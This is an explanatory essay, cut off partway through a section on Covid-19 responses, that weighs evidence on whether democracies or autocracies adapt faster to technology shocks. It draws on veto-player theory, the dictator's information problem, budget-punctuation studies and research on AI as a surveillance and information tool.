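# Do democracies adapt to technology shocks more slowly than autocracies?

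## What would it mean for one kind of government to adapt faster?

New technologies regularly leave governments with laws, budgets or military plans that no longer fit. Some governments catch up in weeks and others take decades. People have long argued about whether states with competitive elections, parliaments and independent courts adapt more slowly than states where one ruler or party can order the change.

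China's response to initial coin offerings, in which firms raise money by selling new digital tokens, supports the view that governments that rule by decree adapt faster. The offerings boomed in 2017. On 4 September that year, the People's Bank of China and six other agencies declared them illegal with immediate effect and told firms to return the money they had already raised. American regulators and courts spent years arguing over which tokens counted as securities.

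The same power also produced a fast decision in Soviet biology, but this one was wrong. In August 1948, with Stalin's backing, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had genetics condemned as a false science. Lysenko held that crops pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Institutes changed their teaching and research almost at once. Biologists who said the decision was wrong lost their posts, and Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko's influence dipped in the mid-1950s but lasted until Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

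Both governments adapted quickly if we measure the time to a decree, but the Soviet Union took sixteen years to adopt a policy that worked.

### Shocks and surprises

A technology shock is a new technology, or a sudden advance in an existing one, that makes current policies or military plans inadequate. A capability surprise is a shock in which someone proves able to do something that governments had not prepared for. One example is Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

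American defence planners have used the second phrase for years. The Defense Science Board (2009), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, traced capability surprises to an adversary adopting a new technology, fielding a known one sooner than expected, or using existing equipment in a new way. Roadside bombs in Iraq, for example, required no laboratory breakthrough. A later National Academies study for the US Navy built on the board's work and defined surprise as an event or capability "for which preparations are not in place" (as quoted on the mailing list Phys-L). By that definition, surprise depends on readiness, however new or old the technology is.

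The board also separated "known" surprises, where the evidence is plain and the country fails to prepare anyway, from "surprising" ones, where the warning is hard to pick out from hundreds of equally plausible possibilities. It studied eighteen events that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite weapon, and concluded that someone had foreseen nearly every one, but that the country had chosen badly which warnings to act on. Its best example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and Roosevelt put $6,000 a year into studying the problem. The larger effort that became the Manhattan Project began only after a second letter, two years later.

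The board picked its cases because they had surprised the country, so its list leaves out the warnings that officials rightly ignored and the ones they heeded in time. Correct warnings are also easier to recognize in hindsight. Still, the diagnosis has lasted. For its 2018 study of strategic surprise, Defense Science Board (2019), the board was again asked to look for technical capabilities on which the department might not be acting enough.

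### Telling democracies from autocracies

A democracy is a government that can lose power in free and competitive elections, and an autocracy is one that cannot. Many governments fall somewhere in between. Researchers mostly sort governments using one of three ratings, which measure slightly different things.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project headquartered at the University of Gothenburg. It asks experts on each country to score several hundred features of that country's politics, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Typically, five or more experts rate each feature, and V-Dem combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

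*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to sort countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy, the executive faces no multiparty election. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but the elections are not free and fair enough, or speech and association are not free enough, for the country to count as a democracy. An electoral democracy meets these standards. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties. The report counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, although measurement error means the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

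In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the American non-profit Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, and the totals determine whether it is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The points reflect the rights people actually enjoy and leave out how well the government performs. This makes the index more useful here, because if it gave points for competent government, a finding that free countries govern competently would be circular.

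Much of the older statistical research uses Polity, an index from the Center for Systemic Peace. It scores countries from −10 to +10 on how rulers gain office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. Countries scoring from −10 to −6 are autocracies, those from +6 to +10 are democracies and those in between are "anocracies", according to Polity's own text, which EDGE Funders reprinted. The public data stop in 2018, and the project lost its US government funding in February 2020.

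The latest classes from Nord and colleagues, and the current scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, are these:

| Country | V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy (possibly liberal) | 0.57 | 81, Free |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy (possibly liberal) | 0.69 | 92, Free |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | 0.24 | 51, Partly Free |
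| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 12, Not Free |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 9, Not Free |

The European Union has no row because it is not a state, and its members range from Denmark, at 0.88, to Hungary, an electoral autocracy at 0.32.

The United States is harder to place than the table suggests. V-Dem has its liberal democracy score falling from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, by far the largest drop in American history since 1789, with a plausible range for 2025 of 0.51 to 0.62. Freedom House took off three points and left the country Free. The Center for Systemic Peace has scored it 0 since January 2025 and no longer calls it a democracy. By the electoral definition it still is one, since V-Dem's experts saw little or no change in the right to vote or the freedom to organise. (They score the conduct of elections only in election years, so that part of the 2025 figure describes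 the 2024 vote.)

Most of the fall came from weaker limits on the president and from pressure on the media. This complicates any study of speed, because people have limits on the executive in mind when they call democracies slow. If Washington makes a rule quickly in 2026, the reason may be that a democracy acted fast or that the country had become less democratic.

Ukraine is also a difficult case because it lies between democracy and autocracy. Freedom House's *Ukraine* (2026) explains that the constitution forbids elections under martial law, which has been in force since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and that the terms of both president and parliament have expired. Nord and colleagues class the country as an autocracy. Yet in 2019 Ukrainians voted out a sitting president, with 73% choosing the challenger. And in July 2025, parliament passed a law putting the two main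 anticorruption agencies under the prosecutor general. Protests broke out in several cities, the European Commission warned that the law could endanger Ukraine's bid for membership, and lawmakers repealed it within days. Ukraine's war with Russia is therefore an imperfect test of democracy against autocracy.

### Four stages and a formula

Adapting takes at least four kinds of work. Officials have to notice the shock. Someone with authority has to decide what to do, and then ministries, regulators or armies have to carry it out. If the response turns out to be wrong, someone has to correct it.

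A government can be good at some parts of adapting and bad at others. Roosevelt's administration had noticed the atomic problem by 1939 but took two more years to decide on a serious programme. The Soviet leadership of 1948 made and carried out its decision very quickly, but then could not correct it. Democracies tend to have more veto players (people or bodies whose consent is needed to change policy), which should make them slower to decide. Autocratic rulers hear less bad news because people are afraid to report it, which should make them slower to notice problems and correct mistakes.

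Studies of speed usually track something like response time, the time from a shock to the first binding measure. A regulation counts, but a speech or a voluntary pledge doesn't. Response time is popular because laws have dates, which makes it easy to calculate. But it doesn't capture whether a government corrects its mistakes, so the ban on genetics counts as a success.

Correction is harder to date, and claims about it often rest on evidence of something else. Freedom House describes democracies as "responsive and capable of course correction" and notes that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have remained Free. That is evidence that democracies last, but it doesn't measure how long they take to withdraw a bad policy. Of the countries rated Not Free in 2005, 71% have also kept their status.

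A simple formula puts first action and correction on the same scale:

*expected time to a sound policy = time to first action + (chance the first action is wrong × time to correct it)*

In an invented example, government A acts 60 days after a shock, is wrong half the time and needs 300 days to correct a mistake. Its expected time to reach a sound policy is 60 + 0.5 × 300 = 210 days. Government B takes 120 days to act, is wrong 30% of the time and needs 100 days to correct a mistake, so its expected time is 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 150 days. B reaches a sound policy 60 days sooner on average, even though it takes twice as long to act.

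B finishes sooner on average, but each government finishes first half the time. When A gets it right, it finishes on day 60, before B has done anything. When A gets it wrong, it finishes on day 360, whereas B finishes by day 220 even if it also makes a mistake. B has the better average because A loses by more. The better choice depends on the shock. If most of the damage comes in the first three months, A's 50% chance of finishing by day 60 may be the better bet, but B is clearly preferable for a slow problem in which a bad rule does lasting harm.

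A modest change would also produce a tie. If A were wrong 30% of the time, as B is, its expected time would fall to 150 days. The result would be the same if A were still wrong half the time but corrected itself in 180 days.

The formula assumes that the correction works. If every new attempt instead carries the same risk of error as the first, the formula needs the expected number of corrections, *p*/(1 − *p*), in place of the chance of error, *p*. A's time then rises to 360 days and B's only to about 163, so the possibility of repeated errors adds much more delay for the government that corrects slowly.

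The formula also treats a day under a wrong policy as no worse than a day under no policy, though a wrong policy sometimes does much more harm. It treats speed and accuracy as separate, though a government that waits another month for evidence will often make fewer mistakes. Someone also has to judge which policies were sound, usually years later and usually with a stake in the answer.

### Why the comparison is hard

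Even with agreed definitions, a raw comparison would mislead, because democracies are richer. Nord and colleagues calculate world averages of the Liberal Democracy Index. The average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 when weighted by population, and at 0.60 in 2000 when weighted by economic output. Both have since fallen, to roughly 0.27 and 0.38, but the average dollar of output still comes from a more democratic country than the one the average person lives in. Richer countries can pay for more laboratories, statisticians and spare factory capacity, which speed up a response under either kind of government. Researchers can compare countries at the same income, but if democracy helps to make countries rich, doing so removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

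There are also very few cases. Of the eighteen surprises on the Defense Science Board's list, perhaps six involved a new weapon or a new use of an old one, and all eighteen happened to the same country. A war or technology race usually provides only one democracy and one autocracy to compare, and the two also differ in size, wealth, geography and which of them started it. A pandemic allows a much better comparison because it hits nearly every state at once, but it is not a technology shock.

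Government collapse also distorts the comparison. Polity gives special codes to years of foreign occupation, breakdown of central authority or political transition. It recommends counting these years as anocracies, while Our World in Data treats them as missing. Either way, an autocracy that collapses stops being counted as one just when its record would be most damaging, which makes autocracies as a group look better than they should. V-Dem, however, still scores Somalia and Yemen. Reclassification can also make freer countries look better. Freedom House counts nineteen countries that fell from Partly Free to Not Free after 2005, and their later failures count against the unfree states, even where the trouble began earlier. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

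The last difficulty is that countries in the same class can differ greatly. China, Venezuela and Tajikistan all score 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index, but nobody would expect them to respond alike to a new AI model. The labels can also be odd near the line between democracy and autocracy. Singapore counts as an electoral autocracy even though it scores higher (0.36) than Nigeria (0.31), which counts as an electoral democracy. This happens because the line depends on elections more than on courts or checks. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between classes "arbitrary".

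A country's type of government may not be a good guide to how its individual agencies behave. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as human oversight that users ignore, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary sharply with the type of regime. The study cannot show how common the features are, since it covers only six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them exist in English. But a police force in a democracy can evidently escape the scrutiny that is supposed to make democracies good at catching their mistakes.

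## Why might either kind of government respond sooner?

Most explanations of why democracies respond slowly concern the difficulty of reaching a decision, because too many people can block it or because each group waits for another to bear the burden. Most explanations of why autocracies respond slowly concern what the ruler doesn't know. If both are right, democracies should be slower when a shock is obvious but divisive, and autocracies should be slower when it is easy to miss.

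### Slow decisions

The best-known account of slow decisions is *Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis. He argues that a policy changes only when every veto player prefers the new policy to the existing one. If there are more veto players, or if they want very different things, fewer changes will satisfy them all.

Suppose two veto players disagree about how strictly to control a technology, on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants 4, the other wants 6, and the present law has the effect of a 5. Any change would please one and annoy the other, so the law stays. Then the technology improves until the same law has the effect of only a 4.5. A lone ruler who wanted 6 would tighten the law at once. The two veto players still can't agree, because the law's effect is now closer to what the first player wants. They can agree to tighten it only when the effect drops below 4. At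 3, the player who wants 4 will accept anything up to 5. At 1, the same player will accept anything up to 7, so the two could agree to go straight to 6.

Veto players can therefore cause a long delay followed by an abrupt change, a pattern political scientists call punctuated policy. How far apart the veto players' preferences are matters more than how many players there are. In this example, a third player who wanted 5 would make no difference, but one who wanted 2 would block any tightening when the effect was 3.

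Democracies accept some of this delay on purpose. *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* (2023), a post on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, describes the friction as a safeguard against the arbitrary use of power. But democracies differ greatly in how much friction they have. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons comes close to being a single veto player, while an American bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Autocracies can also have several veto players, if generals or party factions are strong enough to block the ruler.

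*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains how a country can put off a reform that everyone wants. It considers governments that let inflation continue because no group would accept the taxes needed to stop it. Delay hurts every group, but whichever gives in first pays the larger share of the taxes, and none of them knows how badly delay is hurting the others. Each group therefore holds out, in what economists call a war of attrition.

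Suppose hospitals and software makers must split the $100 million cost of replacing insecure systems. The side that gives in first pays $70 million and the other pays $30 million, so outlasting the other side saves $40 million. Waiting costs each side $2 million a month. Leaving interest aside, waiting another month is worthwhile if the chance that the other side gives in during that month is above 2/40, or 5%. If the split were 55 to 45, outlasting the other side would save only $10 million, and the chance would have to be above 20%. With an even split, neither side would have a reason to wait. A crisis also shortens the standoff by making waiting more expensive. At $4 million a month, with the original 70 to 30 split, the chance would have to be above 10%.

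A ruler who can decide alone who bears the burden of a reform can end the standoff over it immediately, but not every autocrat can do this. *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* (Chan and Zhao, 2016) describes a Chinese bureaucracy in which lower officials continually bargain over small changes to existing policy. Top leaders can force through a drastic reform, as they did with the one-child policy, but they treat coercion as a scarce resource and usually avoid it.

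The political theorist David Runciman emphasizes attitudes more than institutions. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he examined seven crises between 1918 and 2008 and argued that democracies are good at recovering from emergencies but bad at avoiding them. Voters and politicians learn from each recovery that their system survives its mistakes, so they see less reason to act early the next time.

Runciman's argument is plausible but very hard to test. A democracy that ignores a warning fits the theory, and so does one that responds hurriedly and recovers. The argument also describes countries that survived their crises and drew a lesson from surviving. If a shock does most of its damage before anyone can respond, past recoveries are a poor guide, and the argument is more worrying for that kind of shock than for a recession.

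### Slow news

Ronald Wintrobe, an economist, described the matching weakness of autocracies in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator can punish his critics, so people praise him whether or not they support him. The more they fear him, the less he learns from what they tell him. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

In Wintrobe's account, a dictator mainly wants to know who his enemies are, but the same fear also distorts ordinary policy. In Chan and Zhao's account of this information problem in autocracies, officials know more than their superiors about how a policy is working and have good reason to report that it is working well. Officials at each level can make the report look a little better before passing it up.

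The problem may also get worse the longer a ruler stays in power. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a ruler less likely to lose power but gives him more to lose if he falls. In their account, he therefore chooses advisers more for loyalty and less for competence. He then makes worse decisions, and better-informed subordinates can't stop him.

Autocrats try to get round this problem. The Kremlin relies heavily on opinion polls. China lets citizens petition almost any government office, and those offices handle more than 10 million cases a year, although officials often make petitioning difficult or risky to keep the numbers down. Chan and Zhao see a more basic limit to such schemes. Leaders who order an investigation learn about a subject they were already worried about, whereas critics and rivals can raise one that nobody in government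 had considered. A capability surprise is likely to be something nobody in government had considered.

*Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a difference in thresholds. All governments ignore small problems. Elected politicians start to act when they fear losing votes over a problem, and autocrats when they fear a revolt. Voting is much easier and less risky than revolting, so democracies should act on smaller problems than autocracies do.

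This argument works better for food prices than for weapons or software, because the public rarely follows cryptography or protests over an obsolete air-defence plan. For most technology shocks, the warning has to come from engineers, officers or journalists, and a democracy has the advantage only if those people can speak freely and someone in power listens. In the Defense Science Board's cases, somebody had nearly always foreseen the surprise, which suggests that American officials often didn't listen.

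### Six people and a government of three

A government that has noticed a shock may still have the wrong people in charge of the response. *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how easily different political systems replace such people.

In their simplest example, a country has six people, numbered from the most able (1) to the least able (6). Three of them form the government, and its quality is the sum of their abilities. Everyone benefits from a better government, but each person values holding office more than any improvement in the government's quality. A change of government needs the support of a majority of the six and the consent of a fixed number of the incumbents. The country is more democratic when that number is lower, ranging from zero in a perfect democracy to all three in the strictest dictatorship.

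Suppose the worst possible team, {4,5,6}, holds power and only one incumbent has to consent to a change. This team stays in power forever, because its members foresee that any change would eventually lead to all three losing their jobs. Person 4 could keep the job and gain better colleagues by agreeing to join {1,2,4}, but person 1 or 2 would then consent to replacing person 4 with person 3, and a majority would support the swap because {1,2,3} is the best team available. Any other change would also lead to {1,2,3}, since with only six people, a new team must include at least one of persons 1, 2 and 3, and that person would consent to {1,2,3}.

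Now a shock makes person 4 more able than person 3. The best team becomes {1,2,4}, and person 4 can safely agree to it because the others have no better team to move on to. Persons 1, 2 and 3 also support the change, which makes a majority of four, so the new team replaces {4,5,6}. If all three incumbents had to consent, persons 5 and 6 would refuse because they would lose their jobs, and {4,5,6} would stay in power.

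A smaller shock might not have been enough, even with one veto. If person 5 had become more able than person 4 but remained less able than person 3, none of the three incumbents would have been in the best team, and all three would still have refused.

The same rules show how much each extra veto costs. Six people can form 20 different teams of three. If a shock reshuffled everyone's abilities at random, the country would end up with its best team in the following share of cases:

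| Incumbents who must consent | Condition for reaching the best team | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 1 | At least one incumbent belongs in it | 95% |
| 2 | At least two incumbents belong in it | 50% |
| 3 | The incumbents already are the best team | 5% |

However, democracy has a clear advantage only when conditions change. If the original ranking stays fixed and two incumbents must consent, persons 4 and 5 can agree to {1,4,5}, because person 1 alone cannot later push them out. The country then gets a better government than it would if only one incumbent had to consent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that greater democracy sometimes produces a worse government, and that anything short of perfect democracy leaves at least one inferior government that can last forever.

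Egorov gave a more concrete version in Kellogg Insight's *Which Form of Government Is Best?* (2012). In his example, a country at war puts three brilliant generals in charge, and then peace brings a recession. Voters in a democracy can replace the generals with economists, but in a dictatorship the generals hesitate to appoint even one economist because they fear he will bring in others. Egorov predicted that if large crises hit both the United States and China, the United States would recover faster.

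That prediction depends on two strong assumptions. The result for {4,5,6} requires patient incumbents. If person 4 cared only about this year, they would want a seat in {1,2,4} even if it led to dismissal next year, and the bad government would fall without any shock. Shocks also have to be rare. If they came often, each incumbent would have to guess who would be safe after the next one, and the simple results would no longer follow.

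The model also measures democracy only by how many incumbents can block a change. It has no censors, courts or election dates, and everyone sees immediately who has become more able, so the information problem does not arise. Leaving out that problem makes dictatorships look quicker to adapt than they are, and leaving out election dates does the same for democracies, where voters may have to wait years to remove incumbents.

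Finally, a dictator whose position is secure can hire experts very quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues found that "royalty-like" dictatorships may adapt better than "junta-like" ones. Any member of a junta might lose their seat to a clever minister, which a secure king has little reason to fear. Whether China adapts faster than the United States therefore depends partly on how secure China's leaders feel.

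### What budgets show

Political scientists have tested some of these ideas on government budgets, which put a country's priorities into numbers every year. A government that adjusts its spending as problems grow should make many moderate changes, while one that ignores problems and then rushes to catch up should make mostly tiny changes and a few enormous ones.

Kurtosis measures the difference. For each budget line, researchers calculate the percentage change from one year to the next, and then compute:

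*kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean change)²]²*

Kurtosis gives great weight to extreme values because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. If half of 100 budget lines grow by 5% and half shrink by 5%, kurtosis is 1. If 98 stay the same, one grows by 50% and one shrinks by 50%, kurtosis is 50. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

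A single extreme value can dominate this figure, so researchers usually prefer L-kurtosis, a more robust version, which they calculate after ranking the changes by size. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123, and higher values, up to 1, mean more punctuated budgets.

Baumgartner and colleagues used L-kurtosis to test two rival hypotheses about which governments have smoother budgets. The "institutional efficiency" hypothesis is that autocrats face fewer obstacles and can adjust spending as soon as they see the need, which should make their budgets smoother. The "informational advantage" hypothesis is that democracies should have smoother budgets because they hear about problems earlier.

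The team compared each country with itself over time, which holds much of its culture and size constant. They used long budget records from Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Malta, countries whose level of freedom had changed. For the first three, the researchers sorted years by Freedom House rating. For Malta, whose budget records go back to 1827, they compared British colonial rule with home rule and then with independence. They subtracted the growth of the whole budget from the growth of each budget line, so a line that rose 10% while total spending rose 7% counted as a 3% increase.

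| Country | Less free years | L-kurtosis | Freer years | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–06, 2010–14 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–72, 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–78 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–85, 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–10 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 1827–1921 | 0.652 | 1922–36 | 0.569 |
| Malta | | | 2001–11 | 0.483 |

Budgets in all four countries were smoother in the freer years. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that better information outweighs an autocrat's freedom to act. Their overall result held when they used other democracy ratings or the dates of regime changes, and dropping years of economic turmoil in Brazil and Turkey made no real difference.

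The differences are small, though, at 0.07 in Russia, 0.05 in Turkey and 0.03 in Brazil. In Brazil, ordinary kurtosis moves the other way, from 87 in the less free years to 231 in the freer ones, so the finding there depends on the robust measure. For independent Malta, the team dropped spending lines under €1 million because tiny budgets produced huge percentage changes.

The columns also don't separate autocracy from democracy. Only Russia has years that Freedom House rated Not Free, and the study compares them with years when Russia was Partly Free. Brazil's less free years include 1995–2001, when it was electing its presidents. Turkey's include about two decades of elected governments after military rule ended in 1983. The study could therefore underestimate the effect of full autocracy, or it could have picked up something else that changed over time.

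Budgets also differ more between countries than within them. Turkey's budget was more punctuated in its Free years than Russia's was in its Not Free years. Chan and Zhao give earlier estimates of 0.37 for Britain's national budget and 0.54 for that of the United States. By that rough comparison, American budgets were slightly more punctuated than Russian ones under Putin. The gap between the two democracies is more than twice the effect of regime change in Russia, which fits Tsebelis's argument that the number of veto players and the distance between them matter.

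Sebők and Berki (2018), in *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy*, also found lower kurtosis under democracy in a longer record, using 2,580 Hungarian spending observations from 1868 to 2013. But some of Hungary's regime changes affected much more than its elections. When communism fell, the country also moved from a planned economy to a market economy, which alone could change the pattern of budget changes.

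Sebők, Balázs and Molnár (2022), in *Punctuated equilibrium and progressive friction in socialist autocracy, democracy and hybrid regimes*, found only partial support for the informational-advantage hypothesis in Hungary since the Second World War. They compared budgets, laws and parliamentary questions to ministers across the socialist period, the liberal democracy of 1990–2010 and the Orbán governments of 2010–2018. Policy was generally more punctuated without democracy, but the Orbán years did not fall consistently between the other two periods, because the level of punctuation differed between parliamentary debate and spending. The researchers had expected hybrid regimes to be the most punctuated, but found this only in the later stages of policymaking.

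China has by far the most extreme figures. Chan and Zhao studied the spending of 28 provincial-level regions from 1995 to 2012 and found a mean L-kurtosis of 0.87. Guangdong had the smoothest budget, at 0.66, still well above the American national figure. The comparable estimates for local government in democracies were 0.36 for Denmark and 0.40 for the American states. In Hong Kong, L-kurtosis fell from 0.71 in 1946–1985 to 0.49 in 1985–2007, as the territory gained more democratic institutions.

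Chan and Zhao then asked why budgets were more punctuated in some Chinese regions than in others. If the cause is a lack of information, officials who receive more signs of trouble should adjust more often and in smaller steps. Chan and Zhao measured these signs by labour disputes per person, since Chinese leaders worry that disputes will grow into protests. Regions with more disputes tended to have smoother budgets, with a correlation of −0.276 on Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of regions. The region with more disputes had the smoother budget in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

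This is evidence for the information problem from within a single autocracy, where the type of regime can't explain differences between provinces. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because wealthier provinces may have both more factory disputes and better budget offices. Guangdong, at one end of the scale, is rich, industrial and open to foreign business, while Yunnan, at the other, is much poorer. Tibet is also an exception, with many disputes relative to its population but one of the most punctuated budgets in the country.

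There is also some reason to doubt China's very high national average. China reorganised its budget categories in 2007, in the middle of the period, and matching old headings to new ones can create jumps that don't reflect any official's decision. Small budget lines cause a similar problem, but the Chinese average stayed well above the democratic figures when Chan and Zhao removed progressively larger lines.

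### Do smooth budgets mean good adaptation?

All these studies treat frequent moderate changes as a sign that a government is keeping up with its problems. That is reasonable for pensions or roads, where needs change gradually, but less so for technology shocks.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on the order in which budget changes happen, so doubling a cyber-defence budget a month after an attack gives the same result as doubling it ten years later. It also doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes. In the example of 100 budget lines, kurtosis would still be 50 if the two jumps were 5% instead of 50%, so a government that hardly changes its budget can get the same figure as one that overhauls it.

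Sudden shocks may also require sudden increases in spending. Roosevelt's token budget for atomic research grew into a project that cost about $2 billion. That increase is an extreme punctuation on a chart of budget changes, but the mistake was that it came so late. A smoother increase would have been worse if it had also been slower.

The budget evidence makes the veto-player theory less convincing. If freedom from veto players were the main influence on how governments adapt, autocratic budgets should change more smoothly than democratic ones, but in nearly every comparison they change less smoothly. We would expect this pattern if autocrats hear about problems late and then act forcefully. But none of these studies measures response time, so they don't show which kind of government acts first.

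### Can AI tell autocrats what people won't?

Autocracies may be slow mainly because they lack information. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that AI could remove this handicap. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but an AI system might. Machine learning also benefits from having all the data in one place, which is easier for a state that ignores privacy. Von Knebel thinks better information processing is the most likely to disappear of all the advantages that have helped democracies succeed.

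Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had argued nearly the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In their view, an AI system that learns from an autocracy's data also learns the distortions that fear and ideology have introduced. The ruler then gets the same flattering picture as before, but trusts it more because a computer produced it. They thought AI would also harm democracies, mainly by worsening polarisation.

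Von Knebel writes about a shortage of computing power and Farrell and colleagues write about a shortage of accurate data, so both could be right. The Soviet Union had both shortages. More computing power can help a planner who has accurate figures for every factory, but it helps much less when the factory managers are lying.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested the honest-data argument on AI censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using Chinese data. Repression makes people hide what they think, which leaves less for an AI system to learn from. Yang found that automated censorship was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, and that its accuracy fell further during crises, when people started to reveal their real opinions. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

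Yang's task was to find posts that censors would want to remove, which is much narrower than informing a ruler about the state of the country. Today's models are much better at interpreting irony and coded language than those available when Yang did this work, so the loss of accuracy may now be smaller, although they still can't read opinions that people never write down.

Language models can absorb official propaganda too. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state media material in open training data. When they trained an open model further on such material, it gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered more favourably about them in Chinese than in English. An official in Beijing who asks such a model how a policy is going may get an answer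 based partly on the government's own propaganda.

On the other hand, rulers can get some information without relying on frightened officials. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%. True growth of 3% might therefore be reported as 4%. A ruler could use the satellite images to detect the exaggeration without asking a provincial governor. Cameras, payment records and electricity use could provide similar checks, and AI makes them all much cheaper to analyse.

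But monitoring can also suppress the protests that alert rulers to problems. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. If Chan and Zhao are right, visible discontent is one of the few things that make provincial officials change course before a problem becomes severe. Cameras that deter workers from protesting may therefore leave those officials less worried and less well informed.

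AI is therefore likely to help autocrats most with things they can measure and already know to watch, such as harvests, factory output and troop movements. In a technology shock, however, the crucial information is more often an expert's judgement that existing plans no longer work. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might give a ruler a warning that a colonel would withhold. But the ruler would first have to let someone build an adviser that could deliver unwelcome conclusions, and then believe it over the colonel.

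## Who acts first in an emergency, and who corrects mistakes sooner?

Emergencies provide better evidence than budgets of how fast governments act, because lockdowns and evacuations have dates. Covid-19 is the best-measured case. Researchers at the University of Oxford recorded the day on which each government closed schools, banned gatherings or told people to stay at home. The pandemic was not a technology shock, but governments went through the same four stages as they do in one.

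### The first restrictions

Early research suggested that autocracies acted first. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined how far Covid-19 had spread in each country before the government closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces or ordered a lockdown. Democracies waited longer than autocracies, and the most firmly democratic countries waited longest. Many democracies took the same measures once the threat of death was severe enough. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, and the researchers could not explain why.

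In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) estimated the delay in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They calculated how likely a country was, on any given day up to 30 March 2020, to adopt a national measure it did not yet have. They adjusted for wealth, hospital beds, population density and Covid deaths. Each extra point on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, scaled from 0 to 100, reduced the daily likelihood by about 6%. Each country in the same region that had already adopted the measure raised the likelihood by 32%.

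The 6% effect compounds with each additional point of democracy, so a country ten points more democratic than another would be 53% as likely to act on a given day (0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.53). Two or three more adoptions in its region would cancel the difference. The estimate is very imprecise. For a ten-point gap, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% reduction to a 72% reduction.

Countries seem to have acted more in response to each other than to their own outbreaks. Four of the five measures spread to almost 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, and a country's death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted. The strongest democracies copied the most. The estimates imply that when one more nearby country adopted a measure, the daily likelihood of adopting it rose by roughly 50% in a country scoring 90 for democracy, but by only about 15% in a country scoring 70. A democracy that hesitates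 over a drastic step may therefore move quickly once others have taken it, though Sebhatu and colleagues warn that copying may have led some countries to lock down too early or too late. Few OECD members are close to being autocracies, so the study mainly compares democracies with each other.

Autocracies look less quick in larger samples. *Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2020) covers 125 countries from four weeks before each one's first confirmed case to seven weeks after it. Before the first case, restrictions were 32.9% less strict in democracies than in other countries. That gap amounted to two or three points on a 100-point scale, since the average country scored just 7 a week before its first case. After the first case, the gap was only 3%, which could easily be chance, and democracies had caught up within about a week. They also overtook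 other countries in testing, contact tracing and public information, scoring 29% higher after the first case.

Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19*, tested eleven measures in 186 countries and found almost no sign that autocracies imposed restrictions sooner or that democracies gave economic help sooner. They ran 3,696 versions of their analysis, using different ratings of democracy, starting dates and control variables. Simple comparisons showed some differences, but these mostly disappeared once they controlled for factors such as wealth and the quality of government. Cronert, in *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*, found the opposite of Cheibub and colleagues for school closures. In 134 countries, democracies tended to close schools sooner after their tenth confirmed case.

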